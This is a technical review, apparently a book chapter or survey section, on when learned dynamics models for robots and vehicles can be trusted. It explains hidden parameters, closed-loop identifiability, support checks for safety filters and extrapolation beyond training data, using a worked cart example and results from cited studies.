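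Hwangbo and colleagues' key assumption is that a network can infer the internal states from the history. They recommend a history sufficiently longer than all communication delays and the mechanical response time combined. Spacing the readings too far apart can miss fast dynamics, while spacing them too closely makes overfitting more likely. The data also had to cover a wide range of motion frequencies, because otherwise the trained model produced unnatural oscillations.

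For a car, the hidden quantity may be the friction of the road. According to Cosmos' *neural networks stop autonomous cars spinning out*, Spielberg and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a network that received the current measurements and those from three previous time steps. It needed no separate estimate of friction. The training data came from a high-friction racetrack and a low-friction test facility at the Arctic Circle. *IROS 2022 Spielberg Invited Talk* (Spielberg, 2022) reports that the network predicted the car's motion better than a physics model in each case. The physics model did worst on the combined data, where it had a single, average set of parameters, much like the 1.33 kg cart.

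The network learned to recognise the surfaces in its data, but the researchers warned that it does not perform well in conditions it has not experienced, according to The Robot Report. *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, a later Stanford thesis, used neural network models in predictive control on both kinds of surface. According to the thesis, such a controller treats its model as completely certain, so it can perform poorly when the model is wrong.

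### Histories that reveal nothing

A history helps only if the hidden quantity has already affected the recorded motion. Suppose the light cart and the heavy cart have each been cruising at 2 m/s with a force of 1 N. Neither accelerates, so their histories are identical however long they are. A history-based model must still predict the average of the two carts' responses for the first braking step. It can distinguish the heavy cart one step later, but by then that cart can no longer stop before the wall.

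Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, found the same limitation in a simulated robot arm that picks up objects of unrecorded mass. Their model compresses the last 240 ms of joint positions, velocities and torques into four numbers, called the context, which adjust the arm's learned equations of motion. The contexts for different masses largely overlap until the arm lifts the object, then separate. When the payload jumped from 0.1 to 2 kg, the model's gravity and inertia terms for the shoulder joint completed 90% of the correct change within 200 ms.

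To check that the context encoded the payload's mass, Lee and colleagues replaced the context of a recording made with a 3 kg payload with the average context for 0.1 kg. The predicted arm drifted upward as if its load were light, and the error rose to 25.8 cm.

They also compared several models on an arm that traced a figure of eight while its payload grew from 0.1 to 4 kg. The training data only covered masses up to 2 kg. Each model predicted 300 ms ahead. The error is the average displacement of the carried cube, which is 4.8 cm wide.

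| Model | Uses history | Parameters | Error, 0.1–2 kg | Error, 2–4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | 6,545,957 | 4.93 cm | 6.76 cm |
| CaDM | yes | 231,008 | 6.06 cm | 11.40 cm |
| RWM | yes | 956,184 | 7.45 cm | 11.15 cm |
| CaDeLaC | yes | 6,719 | 8.75 cm | 21.41 cm |
| Neural-Fly | yes | 133,719 | 8.05 cm | 22.27 cm |
| DeLaN | no | 12,125 | 6.96 cm | 25.78 cm |

Using a history did not guarantee accuracy. Within the training range, DeLaN, which uses no history, was more accurate than three of the five models that do. Above 2 kg it was the least accurate, but two history-based models were nearly as bad. The models differ in size by up to almost a thousand times, and two used mass labels during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of history. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced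 CaDM, claims generalisation only to nearby unseen dynamics, assuming that systems with similar contexts behave similarly.

A compressed history can also lose information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something needed to choose a safe action. For example, a model trained mostly on gentle cart movements may not keep information about the cart's mass, which matters in an emergency stop.

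### Delay embedding

Takens' theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect that a history of measurements can reveal hidden state. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) states the theorem for a system whose state moves on a compact d-dimensional surface. For almost all smooth dynamics and measurements, 2d + 1 successive readings of a single quantity, called a delay embedding, identify the full state. If the state consists of speed and one hidden variable, d is 2 and five readings are enough. *A concise introduction to Koopman operator theory* (2024) describes an extension to systems with control inputs, in which the model also receives the histories of inputs and disturbances.

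"Almost all" allows exceptions that occur in practice. A cart that stands still always gives a speed of zero, whatever its payload. The theorem also assumes exact readings, and *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders* (2020) warns that small fluctuations can have large effects on the reconstructed state. If a force of 0.5 N pushes each cart from rest for one step, the light cart reaches 0.05 m/s and the heavy one 0.025 m/s. If the speedometer has noise of 0.05 m/s, that step is not enough to tell the two carts apart.

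Longer histories average out some of the noise, but they add input dimensions, so the model needs more data. They also confine the training inputs to a thin surface, which made rollouts of the pendulum model unstable.

### Estimating the hidden quantity during operation

An engineer can also estimate the hidden quantity explicitly and update the estimate as the system runs, rather than relying on a network to infer it from its inputs. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies this approach to conditions such as ice and firm ground. The robot compares its current dynamics with the models it has learned and selects the best match. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) instead presents a method that learns a car's model online, so that a controller can hold a drift after changes to the vehicle make the original model less accurate.

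Both approaches need time to collect evidence. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) explicitly states the usual assumption that the hidden parameter stays constant over a short stretch of the trajectory. If the cart's estimator averages over the last second, the cart can travel 2 m, nearly three times the distance to the wall, before the estimate fully reflects a new payload.

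The control inputs must also reveal the parameter. In *Explore the Context* (2021), the controller first learns from systems with different parameters, then chooses inputs that will provide useful data about a new system. The cruising cart could brake briefly to estimate its payload before it approaches the wall. This works only if the test is safe and the payload stays the same afterwards.

### Covering every possible value

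If the engineer knows only that the mass lies between 1 and 2 kg, the proof can cover the whole range. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) calls the corresponding goal for controllers robustness, meaning worst-case performance over a set of dynamics parameters. For the cart, the simplest method is to add a disturbance to the averaged model. The model's error for a mass in this range is at most 0.0125·|v − 2u|, which never exceeds 0.15 m/s in the rectangle. With a disturbance of that size at every step, the stopping distance is at most 0.82 m, so the proof for the wall at 0.70 m correctly fails.

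The disturbance bound is slightly higher than the heavy cart's 0.80 m because it also allows the error to stay at 0.15 m/s as the cart slows. It affects the light cart more, which has to start braking 0.82 m from the wall although it needs only 0.45 m. A history can reduce this extra distance by ruling out part of the range, but until it does, the planner has to treat the cart as heavy.

The guarantee depends entirely on the assumed mass range. A 3 kg cart needs about 1.15 m to stop, and a log of lighter carts can't establish the maximum load that someone may put on a cart.

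### When the model receives an estimate

Making the hidden quantity an input solves the problem only if its value is right. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same World, Different Knowledge* on a simulated quadrotor. Their model receives the vehicle's mass and a thrust calibration, which relates the motor command to the actual thrust. Both values can be exact in simulation, but on a real vehicle they are estimates. The model can then receive the same mass estimate for vehicles with different true masses, so some aliasing returns.

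The quadrotor had to reach a goal within 12 s without touching anything, in 100 scenes not used for training. The main model added learned corrections to a physics model. With exact inputs, it succeeded in 69% of the scenes. Min and colleagues then supplied a mass 10% too high and a thrust calibration 10% too low, without changing the vehicle or the model, and success fell to 8%. With the mass 10% too low and the thrust calibration 10% too high, success was 18%. The training data varied mass and thrust by up to 50%, so a support check would typically have accepted the incorrect values.

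The two errors reinforce each other, so the model predicts about 18% too little acceleration from a given thrust, or 22% too much when the errors are reversed. By contrast, four models with exact inputs all succeeded in 68% or 69% of the scenes, although their median position errors after one second ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 cm.

The remedy was to train on the same flights with false calibration values, drawn at random within 20% of the true ones and held fixed within each training example. Success under the original error rose from 8% to 65%, and it was 68% with exact values. The retrained model relied less on the calibration (the same error now shifted its predicted position by 9 cm instead of 62 cm) and more on its history of states and actions. However, freezing its summary of that history early in the flight did not measurably reduce success, so the study does not show that continuing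 to update the summary helped. With sensor noise and delay but correct calibration, the retrained model had 66 successes, somewhat fewer than the original's 73.

Min and colleagues also studied wind, which the quadrotor cannot measure. In strong wind with obstacles, a model trained without a wind input succeeded in 44% of the scenes. A model trained with the true wind, but with that input set to zero in flight, succeeded in 39%. When a second network estimated the wind from the last 0.6 s of flight, success rose to 67%, about the same as with the true wind.

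The wind estimator also uses the mass and thrust calibration, so errors in these values can affect the prediction both directly and through the wind estimate. The table gives success rates in strong wind when the supplied mass is 10% too high and the thrust calibration is 10% too low.

| Training of the wind estimator | Correct values | Wrong values in the estimator only | Wrong values in estimator and model |
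|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calibration | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Randomly perturbed calibration | 57% | 56% | 56% |

Perturbed training helps when only the estimator has the wrong calibration values, but it hurts when the dynamics model also has them. The estimator attributes unexplained acceleration to wind, so if its values understate the thrust, it infers extra wind in the direction of the thrust. A dynamics model with the same values understates the thrust by a similar amount, and the extra wind largely corrects its prediction. Perturbed training teaches the estimator to ignore calibration errors, which weakens this correction.

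Min and colleagues could not detect a preference for either estimator when they reversed the shared error. Their evidence comes from one simulated quadrotor, and they chose the 10% errors as a stress test and did not base them on measurements of real vehicles.

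## Covered states with too little variation in the control input

Even a log that records every relevant quantity can leave the effect of the control input undetermined if the input varies too little at each state. This often happens because a feedback controller chose the input. The data may then include every state the machine will visit but only a small fraction of the possible state-input pairs.

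### A cart that always brakes

Suppose the rule u = −2v sets the cart's force throughout data collection, so the motor always brakes in proportion to the speed. The engineer starts many runs at speeds between −2 and 2 m/s, and the log covers that whole range. The sensors are exact and the cart carries no hidden payload. Putting the rule into the cart's equation gives a next speed of

0.95v + 0.1(−2v) = 0.75v.

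The engineer fits the model "next speed = av + bu". On every recorded transition u = −2v, so the model predicts (a − 2b)v and fits the data perfectly whenever a − 2b = 0.75. The true values, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.75 and b = 0, which would mean that the force does nothing and strong drag slows the cart. At 2 m/s with no force, the model with b = 0 predicts a next speed of 1.5 m/s, but the real cart slows only to 1.9 m/s.

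For any model that satisfies the equation, the error is

|b − 0.1| · |u + 2v|.

This is zero at every recorded pair, so the log does not constrain b. More runs under the same controller add no information about b, and the test error on held-out data from those runs is zero.

Fitting software still has to return one answer. With a very small penalty on large weights, least squares picks the solution with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.15 and b = −0.30. In this model, pushing the cart forward slows it down. A planner using the model would therefore push forward with 0.5 N to stop the cart from 1 m/s, but the real cart would continue at 1 m/s because that force exactly balances the drag.

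The support here is only the line segment of state-input pairs on which u = −2v. The pair of 2 m/s and no force lies well off that line, so none of this is a failure inside the support. It looks like one only if support is mistakenly measured over states alone, because a speed of 2 m/s then counts as covered. Kidambi et al. and Kang et al. avoided this mistake by defining their criteria over state-action pairs.

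Checking pairs catches this query, since the nearest recorded pair is 1.8 away, but it can still miss errors closer to the data. Balls of radius 0.3 around the recorded pairs cover a strip around the line, and at the edge of that strip the model with b = −0.30 is already wrong by 0.27 m/s. As with the missed friction peak, the Lipschitz bound does not reveal the error if the engineer estimates its constant from the log.

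### What feedback hides

Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a system from data when a fixed, noise-free linear feedback sets the input and no outside signal is added. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a first-order system like the cart. If the input is always −f times the output, adding fγ to the cart's a and γ to its b leaves the fit unchanged for any number γ. Random disturbances to the system do not resolve this ambiguity, because the input is still −f times the disturbed output.

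As long as the cart is controlled by u = −2v, every model with a − 2b = 0.75 predicts its motion exactly, so a proof about that controller is valid with any of them. Not knowing a and b individually becomes a problem when someone uses the model to choose a different controller.

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, makes this distinction precise for linear systems with a cost on the state and the input. Liu calls a change to the model invisible if it leaves the system's behaviour under the current optimal feedback unchanged. An invisible change is harmless if it also leaves the optimal controller unchanged. For example, if drag stopped the cart within one step, the best force would be zero however strongly the motor acted, so a change to b would be harmless. With the cart's actual drag, b does affect the best controller. Liu proves that if some invisible change is not harmless, the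 extra cost of not knowing the system must grow with the square root of the running time, even if the engineer starts from a nearly correct model. If all invisible changes are harmless, the extra cost need grow no faster than the logarithm of the running time.

Controlling a system well can make its data less informative about the dynamics. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows this for systems where the optimal controller's own data do not determine the parameters. On these systems, any controller that stays close to optimal also produces data with relatively little information about the parameters.

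### Crash-free data near an obstacle

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in data for neural networks in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*. Their first test system is a simulated vehicle that drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. It must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.4 m. The model, DreamerV3, takes overhead images of the scene, compresses each one into a list of numbers called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the steering input.

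The training data contain only trajectories without crashes, some with expert steering and some with random steering. Many of the recorded positions are close to the obstacle, so the states there are well covered. But a vehicle close to the obstacle avoids a crash only if it steers away, so leaving out crashes also leaves out the other steering inputs. The recorded steering therefore varies little near the obstacle, where it matters most.

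A given steering rate turns the vehicle by the same angle whether it is near the obstacle or far from it, but the learned model responded only weakly to steering near the obstacle. To measure the shortfall, Yu and colleagues changed the steering in recorded situations, encoded the image that would really have followed, and compared that encoding with the model's prediction. The model underestimated the effect of even small changes in steering, and the error grew with the size of the change.

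They then tested whether three support scores would flag the altered steering. For each score, they used separate data to set a rejection threshold that would accept about 90% of familiar inputs. This calibration does not guarantee that the score will reject unfamiliar inputs.

- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the predicted next latent state to the closest predictions for the training data. On average, it stayed below the threshold for every size of steering change.
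- The ensemble score is the disagreement among ten networks. It rose on average, but in individual situations it sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the data.
- The flow-matching score comes from a network that learns to transform the predictions for the training data into a standard bell curve. A prediction scores high if the transformation sends it far from the centre. This score responded most, but it still accepted some dangerous steering inputs.

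The nearest-neighbour score checks only the predicted outcome, not the control that led to it. At 2 m/s, the cart model with b = 0 predicts a next speed of 1.5 m/s for every force. That speed is in the log, so the score would accept every force. With no force, the true equation predicts 1.9 m/s, which is 0.4 m/s above the highest recorded next speed, so the score could reject the correct prediction and accept the wrong one.

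The ten networks in the ensemble are trained to reproduce the dynamics model's predictions rather than the real outcomes. If the model barely responds to steering, they can all reproduce that error and agree with each other. The flow-matching network takes the control as a direct input, which may be why it did better.

### A condition for accepting large errors

Yu and colleagues prove a proposition that states when this failure must occur. Take a state and a control u* recorded there, and let d be the distance from u* to some other control u. Three conditions must hold for every feasible control within a radius r of u*:

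- The true next latent state differs from the one under u* by at least m·d.
- The predicted next latent state differs by at most L_F·d, where L_F is smaller than m.
- The score changes by at most K times the change in the prediction.

Let ε₀ be the model error at u*, and let γ be the margin by which the score at u* lies below the rejection threshold. Then, for any error threshold E, the score accepts u even though the model error exceeds E whenever

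(E + ε₀)/(m − L_F) < d ≤ min{r, γ/(K·L_F)}.

The true outcome changes quickly as the control changes, while the prediction stays close to a familiar one, so the error grows faster than the score. The lower limit on d guarantees a large error, and the upper limit keeps the score within its margin.

Suppose m = 1, L_F = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.05, E = 0.15, γ = 0.1 and K = 1. The lower limit is 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 and the upper limit is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If r is at least 0.5, every feasible control whose distance d from u* is more than 0.25 and at most 0.5 passes the check with an error above 0.15. At d = 0.4, for example, the true outcome moves by at least 0.4 and the prediction by at most 0.08. Even if the initial error of 0.05 offsets part of this difference, the error is at least 0.27. The score rises by at most 0.08, which is less than the margin of 0.1.

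The proposition covers only some failures. If L_F were 0.4, the lower limit would be 0.33 and the upper limit 0.25, so no control would satisfy both, but the score could still fail. A score that also depends directly on the control can change more when the control changes. If that dependence can change the score by up to 0.3 per unit of control change, the upper limit in the first example falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the proposition no longer guarantees a failure.

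A smaller error at the recorded control makes the problem worse because it lowers the limit at which the proposition applies. An accurate fit to the recorded controls therefore does not prevent errors at nearby ones.

### Training the model to respond

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is an extra term in the training objective, known as a regulariser. It penalises a model whose predictions barely change with the control. If F(z, u) is the predicted next latent state, the penalty is the average of

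max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂u‖²),

where ‖∂F/∂u‖² is the sum of the squares of all the partial derivatives of F with respect to the control. The penalty disappears once this sum reaches the target g.

The average includes only the training pairs with the smallest nearest-neighbour distances, which make up 30% of the pairs in the steering task. The other pairs lie where less data constrains the model, and forcing it to respond strongly there could amplify its errors. Training first runs without the penalty, for 100,000 of the 200,000 steps in this task, and then updates the set of included pairs every 10,000 steps.

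To test the effect on safety, they used each score as a filter on a controller that steered at random. The filter replaced any proposed control that scored above the threshold with the lowest-scoring sampled alternative. They repeated the test on a real four-legged robot with two cameras. The training data for this test was 60 minutes of crash-free driving with three commands (left, straight and right). On the robot, the ensemble filter also looked several predicted steps ahead. The table gives the share of runs without a crash.

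| System | Score | Ordinary model | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, 200 runs | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated vehicle, 200 runs | Ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Simulated vehicle, 200 runs | Flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Real robot, 50 runs | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, 50 runs | Ensemble | 15% | 75% |
| Real robot, 50 runs | Flow matching | 90% | 100% |

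The regulariser helped in all six comparisons, but some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The ensemble's gain in simulation is 12 runs out of 200, and the flow-matching model's gain on the robot is five runs out of 50. The ensemble's large gain on the robot is hard to assess, because neither 15% nor 75% of 50 runs is a whole number.

In a third task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm's controller and the filter both learned entirely inside the dynamics model. Over 1,000 runs, the regulariser cut failures from 11.8% to 4.7%, but unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so part of the gain in safety came from not completing the task. Increasing the target g from 8 to 12 raised failures to 12.8%, slightly worse than with no regulariser.

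These gains came mainly from better detection rather than better predictions. In the steering task, the average error in predicting the next latent state for recorded controls fell by only about 2%. When Yu and colleagues applied the penalty to just 10% of the training pairs, this error rose by 19%, yet the share of crash-free runs under the nearest-neighbour filter increased from 60% to 71.5%. They write that their objective "does not guarantee accurate prediction under arbitrary controls."

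The penalty depends on the size of the response, not its direction. For the cart, the squared derivative is b², so b = −0.1 meets a target of 0.01 as well as the true b = 0.1 does. With b = −0.1 and a = 0.55, the model still fits the log perfectly, but at 2 m/s with no force it predicts 1.1 m/s. Its error is 0.8 m/s, twice that of the model with b = 0. Determining the sign requires data with different inputs or prior knowledge of the system.

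### Varying the input on purpose

The classical remedy is to collect data with persistently exciting inputs, which vary enough for the data to determine all the unknown parameters. According to *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021), such inputs excite a system in every direction, so the error of the fitted model tends to zero as the amount of data grows.

For the noise-free cart, very little variation is enough to determine a and b. Pelckmans suggests switching between two feedback rules. Driving the cart with u = −v some of the time gives a next speed of 0.85v, so a − b = 0.85. Together with a − 2b = 0.75, this gives b = 0.1 and a = 0.95. He also suggests adding an outside signal to the feedback.

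Prior knowledge reduces the need for either. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) notes that an experiment has to excite only the uncertain parts of a system. An engineer who already knows that a is 0.95 can calculate b from the original log. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) adds that experiments should most strongly excite the parameters that matter for the control task.

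Many machines cannot run without their controllers, so the extra signal has to be added to the feedback. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural network models, and also restricts the network to models that the known controller would stabilise. For the cart, u = −2v stabilises every model that fits the log, so this restriction would not help without the extra signal to tell those models apart.

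That signal also pushes the machine away from where the controller would hold it. Suppose the cart has to stay near rest while the engineer collects data. Its force is −2v plus a random push of h newtons forwards or backwards, and disturbances change its speed by 0.01 m/s in either direction at each step. The worst sequence of pushes and disturbances brings the cart to a speed of 0.4h + 0.04 m/s, while the typical error in the fitted b after N transitions is 0.01/(h√N).

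If the speed limit is 0.24 m/s, h can be as large as 0.5 N, and 100 transitions are enough to determine b to within about 2%. If the limit is 0.08 m/s, h can be only 0.1 N, and the same precision requires 2,500 transitions, 25 times as many.

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse the same trade-off for linear systems with several variables and describe exploration and safety as "fundamentally at odds." They add bounded noise to a controller they designed to respect the limits despite that noise and the errors in the current model. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks as the noise grows, but in a simulated example, tighter limits on the state reduced the largest noise they could allow.

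Their method needs a rough model with known error limits before it starts. So does the cart calculation, because the worst-case speed depends on b, the number the engineer is trying to learn. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, warn that exciting a poorly understood system can violate its limits or damage it. Their method, also for linear systems, starts with cautious inputs and a deliberately wide range of possible models, then allows stronger excitation as the data narrow that range. It needs no informative data in advance, but it needs a prior distribution over the system's parameters, and its safety guarantee holds only with high probability.

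A small signal works for the cart because the model is linear, so b has the same value everywhere. A neural network isn't constrained this way, so small variations around the usual steering determine its response only near that steering, and its error can still be large at larger deviations. Near an obstacle, those larger deviations cause crashes, so the engineer cannot safely record their outcomes on the real machine and has to get them from a simulator, tests with a soft obstacle or the known physics of steering.

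## Accurate predictions outside the training data

Known physics can also make a model accurate where there are no data. Suppose an engineer logs the cart's position along with its speed and force, and every run takes place on the first 10 m of a flat track. The next speed is 0.95v + 0.1u wherever the cart is, so a model fitted to these runs is just as accurate at 100 m. A query there is 90 m from the nearest record, and it would fall outside a union of small balls, a convex hull or a density level set that included position.

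The model is also exact at 4 m/s, twice the highest speed in the log. If the engineer knows that the rule has the form av + bu, two clean transitions determine it. A cart coasting at 1 m/s slows to 0.95 m/s, so a = 0.95. A 2 N push from rest brings the cart to 0.2 m/s, so b = 0.1. At 4 m/s with no force, the model predicts 3.8 m/s, which is correct. The model with the spurious term 0.001v⁵ is wrong by about 1 m/s at that speed.

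The Lipschitz bound on model error covers both cases because its derivation does not require the query to be close to a training pair. If the error does not depend on position, distance along the track does not increase the bound. The Lipschitz constant L is zero at every speed if the system and the model are both linear and agree on the data.

Both predictions depend on a structural assumption, which is a claim about the form of the dynamics that also holds outside the recorded region. The cart's position can be ignored only while the track stays flat. If the track slopes down by 3% after 50 m, gravity adds about 0.03 m/s per step, and the model's predictions there are too low by that amount, the same error that invalidated the cart's first proof.

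Symmetries and conservation laws also extend a model in this way. If the cart behaves identically in both directions, data from driving forwards determine how it moves backwards. If two 1 kg carts collide and lock together, conservation of momentum makes their shared velocity the average of their earlier velocities, even at speeds that nobody has recorded. *Neural Robot Dynamics* reduced the data it needed by assuming that a robot's location and heading don't affect its dynamics and leaving them out. The same assumption lets its model work in places the robot has never visited.

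### A cart with a speed limiter

Suppose a second cart is identical except that a limiter caps its speed at 3 m/s. From any recorded speed and force, the next speed is at most 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.4 m/s, so the limiter never acts while the log is recorded. Both carts therefore produce the same log and the same fitted model. At 2.9 m/s with a force of 5 N, this model predicts 3.26 m/s, which is right for the original cart, but the limited cart only reaches 3.0 m/s.

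At speeds the limited cart can reach, the model's one-step error never exceeds 0.35 m/s, but it leads to large errors over a long run. Under a constant 5 N force from rest, the model predicts that the cart's speed approaches 10 m/s and that it covers 100 m in 12 s. The limited cart takes about 34 s to cover that distance.

The engineer cannot detect the problem with held-out data from the log. A sensible check on extrapolation would be to fit the model to speeds below 1.5 m/s and test it between 1.5 and 2 m/s, but the model would pass for either cart. Knowing that the next speed changes slowly with speed and force does not help either. That assumption excluded the 10 m/s bump between the grid points, but it does not exclude the limited cart, whose equation is nowhere steeper than the original one.

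### What data from one region determine

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem for systems that have no control inputs and several possible long-term behaviours. The starting states that lead to one of these behaviours form its basin of attraction. A trajectory never leaves its basin, so data from one basin contain no states from another.

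Their main example is the Duffing system, a mass on a nonlinear spring with friction. With position x and velocity y, its acceleration is

αx − βx³ − δy,

where α, β and δ are positive. The mass comes to rest at either √(α/β) or −√(α/β). If α = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, these resting points are at about 3.16 and −3.16.

Göring and colleagues judge a model by its long-run behaviour rather than its error at one state. They compare how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space, and measure the share of starting states from which the model's trajectory ends up in the wrong place or with the wrong kind of motion. We call these measures the reconstruction error.

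Their Theorem 4.1 concerns SINDy and similar methods, which find a weight for each function in a fixed library. If the library contains the right functions, a single suitable trajectory from one basin determines the weights, so the model is right in every basin. A trajectory is suitable if no weighted sum of the library functions is zero all along it unless every weight is zero.

The log of the cart that always brakes does not meet this condition, because every record satisfies u + 2v = 0. Göring and colleagues give an example of a system with two closed orbits, where only the outer orbit satisfies an equation of this kind. SINDy recovered the system from a trajectory containing the inner orbit but not from one containing the outer orbit.

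A conservation law can cause the same difficulty. In suitable units, a frictionless oscillator stays on a circle x² + y² = E, where E depends on its energy. If the library contains a constant, x² and y², one trajectory therefore does not determine their weights. With quadratic functions, a second trajectory at a different energy removes the ambiguity.

Göring and colleagues provide a procedure for checking whether a trajectory is suitable, but the library is harder to check. They point out that a poor fit to the training data strongly suggests that the library lacks an important function. But a good fit does not show that the library is complete, since one with only v and u fits the limited cart's log perfectly.

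SINDy's model of the Duffing system was at best locally correct when the library lacked the cubic term. With the coefficients above, the acceleration near the left resting point is approximately −2(x + 3.16) − 0.5y. A linear model can match this, but it pulls the mass toward the left resting point from everywhere. At the right resting point, it gives an acceleration of about −12.6, when the true value is zero. A very large library leaves the weights undetermined, so adding every plausible function does not solve the problem.

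Theorem 4.2 concerns models that can represent any smooth dynamics. If no single trajectory of the system passes through the whole unseen region, infinitely many such models have zero reconstruction error in the training basin and at least some fixed positive error in the unseen region. An argument like the one with the bump makes this plausible, since a smooth change confined to the unseen basin does not alter any trajectory in the training basin.

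The theorem leaves open whether training might still pick one of the correct models. To find out, Göring and colleagues trained three widely used kinds of black-box model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed in the other basin. The same architectures fitted both basins almost perfectly when the training data covered both, so they were flexible enough to represent both.

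Starting from a correct model did not prevent the failure. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that were accurate in both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from one basin. The error in that basin stayed about the same, but the error in the other rose roughly 20-fold. They found that the correct weights were at a saddle point of the training objective, from which the objective falls in some directions. With data from only one basin, training could move away from these weights in more directions without raising the objective. Recurrent networks also start out biased towards simple dynamics. With the small initial weights that are usual in this field, every untrained network they examined had just one resting point.

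### Reservoir computers that found an unseen resting point

In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) obtained a more favourable result on the Duffing system using reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the output weights, by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained a 75-node network on ten trajectories that all came to rest on the left, then gave it the first ten observations of each new trajectory. The network correctly placed a second resting point on the right, and its predictions of where the mass would settle were wrong mainly near the boundary between the basins. The method worked even when the data contained only positions.

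This success depended on the range of the training trajectories, whose starting positions and velocities ran from −10 to 10. With a range of ±8 or ±6, the network still predicted the second resting point but made errors for starting states far from the centre. With ±4, it failed to predict the resting point at 3.16 and instead predicted a false one near 1.11. When the range was at least about ±7, data from one basin were as useful as data from both.

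With these coefficients, a mass released at rest at x = 8 has enough energy to cross the centre. Trajectories that start far out can therefore pass through both sides before settling on the left, so the training data can include motion on the same side as the unseen basin. This may be one reason the wide range helped. Accuracy fell when the test trajectories started well outside the training range, whichever basins the training data came from.

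The result is consistent with Theorem 4.2, under which many, though not necessarily all, perfectly fitting models are wrong outside the training data. Norton and colleagues accept that the dynamics in one part of the state space do not determine those in another, so a successful method must favour some kinds of model over others. They suggest that penalised regression favours simple models. A simple model that fits the training data remains accurate outside it for the Duffing system and the original cart, but not for the cart with a limiter.

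### How ordinary networks continue beyond the data

Outside the training data, the predictions of many ordinary networks continue in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They prove that the predictions of an extremely wide network with one hidden layer approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, with the deviation in slope shrinking in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. In their experiments with networks of practical sizes, the predictions became almost straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

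This suits the original cart. Xu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, such a network learns a linear function exactly everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin. The cart's rectangle of speeds and forces surrounds the origin, but a log of only forward driving would not. When Xu and colleagues restricted some training inputs to one sign or held one constant, the errors outside the data were much larger.

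Linear extrapolation is inaccurate for most nonlinear functions. Suppose the cart's drag when it moves forwards is 0.25v² newtons instead of 0.5v. At 2 m/s, the drag is 1 N, with a slope of 1 N per m/s. A network that continues at this slope gives 3 N at 4 m/s and 9 N at 10 m/s, but the true values are 4 N and 25 N. Its predicted next speed is therefore too high by 0.1 m/s at 4 m/s and 1.6 m/s at 10 m/s.

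An engineer who knows that drag depends on v² can supply v² as an input, so the network only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues did something similar for a graph network that predicts how bodies move under gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the network extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then added the nonlinear part of the law of gravity as an input for each pair of bodies. This greatly reduced the errors outside the training range, even though the network could have calculated the new input from the others.

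The choice of unit is also a structural assumption. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, extrapolated well when the true function was a tanh and the data covered a wide enough range, but not for other functions. A tanh network trained on the cart's log would eventually predict a maximum speed even for the cart without a limiter, and the log would not determine the value of that maximum.

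### When the assumed forces are slightly wrong

A long rollout may require very precise structural knowledge. *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing* (Zhang and Cornelius, 2022) tested this on the pendulum above three magnets, using the same kind of model that later became unstable when trained on more trajectories. The task was again to predict which magnet the bob would settle near, which random guessing gets right a third of the time.

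| Nonlinear functions in the model | Training trajectories | Correct magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generic bell-shaped functions | 100 | 53% |
| Exact magnetic forces | 1 | 85% |
| Exact magnetic forces, time step 100 times shorter | 1 | over 98% |
| Magnetic forces with magnet coordinates wrong by up to 0.01 | 100 | below 50% |

When the model was given the exact force functions, training on one trajectory that ended at one magnet was enough to predict all three basins well. The model only had to learn the weights of these known functions, as in Theorem 4.1. Models with generic functions fitted their 100 training trajectories almost perfectly but still predicted the wrong magnet nearly half the time. Models with polynomials did worse, and most of their rollouts went to infinity.

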